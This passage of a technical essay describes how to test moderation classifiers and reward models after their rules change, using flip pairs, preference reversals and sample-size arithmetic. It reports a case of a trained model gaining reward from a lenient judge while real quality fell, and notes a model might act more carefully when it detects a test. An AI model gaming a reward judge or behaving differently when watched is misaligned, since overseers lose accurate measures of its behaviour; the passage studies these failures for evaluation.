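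| Permit insults to private people and forbid insults to public figures | The verdicts on the two insults swap | It responds to how lenient the rule sounds |

The last control rules out a shortcut that CoPE's strictness variants allowed. The mirrored rule has an exemption of the same size and tone, so a model cannot answer correctly under both rules just by being lenient.

Rewording the old rule also provides the baseline that the experiment with reversed criteria lacked. If the new rule changes 60% of the verdicts on insults to senators and rewording the old rule changes 15%, the exemption accounts for roughly 45 percentage points of the change.

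To measure recovery, the tester gives the classifier a few messages labeled under the new rule and tests it again. Lamaakal and colleagues use 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples for each changed concept. The tester should run this with both the examples and the rule's text, with the examples alone, and with the text alone. The comparison shows how many labeled examples the text can replace. The full sets also show what the classifier learned from the examples, for instance whether it now also allows threats against politicians.

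### The version for reward models

For a reward model, each item is a prompt with two responses. Annotators count the words in each response, the required steps it covers, and its factual errors. The old criterion favors the response that covers more steps, and the new criterion favors the shorter response. Both criteria favor a response without factual errors over one with them.

| Response A | Response B | Thoroughness | Brevity |
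|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps in 300 words | Four steps in 80 words | A | B |
| Ten steps in 80 words | Four steps in 300 words | A | A |
| No errors | Two errors, same steps and length | A | A |

Only the preference in the first pair reverses. The second pair detects a reward model that treats "thorough" as "long", and the third detects one that stops accounting for accuracy when the criterion changes. The same four cells apply here. Training might cover recipes and repair guides, while the held-out pairs concern legal forms, where a thorough answer has to cover exceptions as well as steps.

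Let d(c) = r(x, a, c) − r(x, b, c) be the difference between the two scores under criterion c. The reward model passes the reversing pair if

d(thoroughness) > 0 and d(brevity) < 0.

The tester should check the ranking as well as the raw scores, because a criterion that lowers both responses' scores by two points leaves their ranking unchanged. If the model compares responses side by side, the tester should show them in both orders and require the same choice each time.

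The tester then trains two copies of a small language model, the first on the scores for thoroughness and the second on the scores for brevity. On fresh prompts, the first should cover more steps, the second should write less, and neither should make more errors than before. People or separate programs should count the steps, words and errors, because the reward may rise for other reasons.

Fan and Yoon (2026) found such a case in *MetaRubric*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge that supplied the reward. In both runs, the reward rose while scores on separate questions from a panel of three stronger judges fell. One cause was that the training judge gave credit for things the response did not contain. For example, one criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge marked it as met when the response only mentioned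 that guidelines differ by region.

GPT-5.5 was given 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and told to delete the content that a criterion required. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, still gave credit in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases, respectively. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, and the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content lowered the rates by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

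A reward model could pass every reversing pair and still give this kind of credit, because both responses in a pair contain real content. In the training run, a language model may learn to produce empty answers that score well. The tester should repeat the run with several random seeds, since a flaw might show up in one run but not another.

### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose a classifier passes 280 of 400 flip pairs, or 70%. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

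sqrt(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 0.023,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about plus or minus 4.5 points. Halving the margin would take 1,600 pairs.

Repeated use of the same messages widens it. If each message appears in m pairs, and the results for one message have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each of 100 messages appears in four pairs and the correlation is 0.5, the factor is 2.5. The 400 pairs then carry as much information as 160 independent pairs, and the margin of error is 7.1 points.

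PolicyShiftBench has 2,000 instances but only 265 images. For a model with 70% accuracy, the margin of error would be 2.0 points if the instances were independent and about 5.5 if the verdicts on each image were either all right or all wrong. The actual margin is somewhere between. Song and colleagues report that scores usually varied by less than a point when they repeated an evaluation, but they used the same images each time, so that figure does not include variation from the choice of images. Similarly, 3,495 of HateCheck's original 3,901 messages came from 460 templates.

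Comparing two classifiers on the same pairs is more precise than comparing their scores on separate sets of pairs. Suppose that, out of 400 shared pairs, the first classifier passes 40 that the second fails, and the second passes 20 that the first fails. The difference is 5 points, with a margin of about 3.8. With a separate set of 400 pairs for each classifier, the margin would be about 6.4 points, too wide to show that they differ.

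The number of new kinds and rules matters too. Four new kinds with pass rates of 95%, 90%, 85% and 10% also average 70%, and testing more messages of those four kinds would not show how the classifier handles a fifth. Testing one new rule likewise doesn't show how a model handles others, and an average over several rules can hide a failure like PolicyShiftGuard-7B's on the bank's identity check. A tester should therefore hold out several rules of different forms and report the result for each.

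### What the test cannot show

Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model's boundary is in the wrong place near that item, but a model can pass and still have the boundary wrong elsewhere nearby. The four cells have the same limit, so a classifier that passes 95% of the sets may still fail on a kind of message that no one included.

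The test may also miss failures that depend on facts no one recorded. If the annotators do not note how often a sender has written, no rule in the test can depend on it, and a classifier that cannot tell a single friendly message from the fortieth that day would lose no points. Adding a fact later means going back over all 4,000 messages, so the platform's moderators should help choose which facts to record at the start.

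A failed test also doesn't show why the classifier failed. Röttger and colleagues tested two classifiers with the same architecture but different training data and found different weaknesses, which suggests that the data mattered. To find out whether a classifier misses mock praise because its training data lacked examples, a developer would have to train it on some and then test it on yet another kind of insult.

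Finally, a capable model might recognize that it is being tested. Sets of five tidy messages about one senator don't look like a real moderation queue, and a model that noticed this could apply the rule more carefully than it normally would. The tester can scatter the messages among real posts, present each in a fresh conversation and have people annotate some of the real posts in the same way. If the model does clearly worse on those posts than on test messages with the same recorded facts, the test scores overstate how well it handles real posts, though the reason might be that the real posts are harder. If it does equally well on both, it may still behave differently in a situation that neither sample contains.
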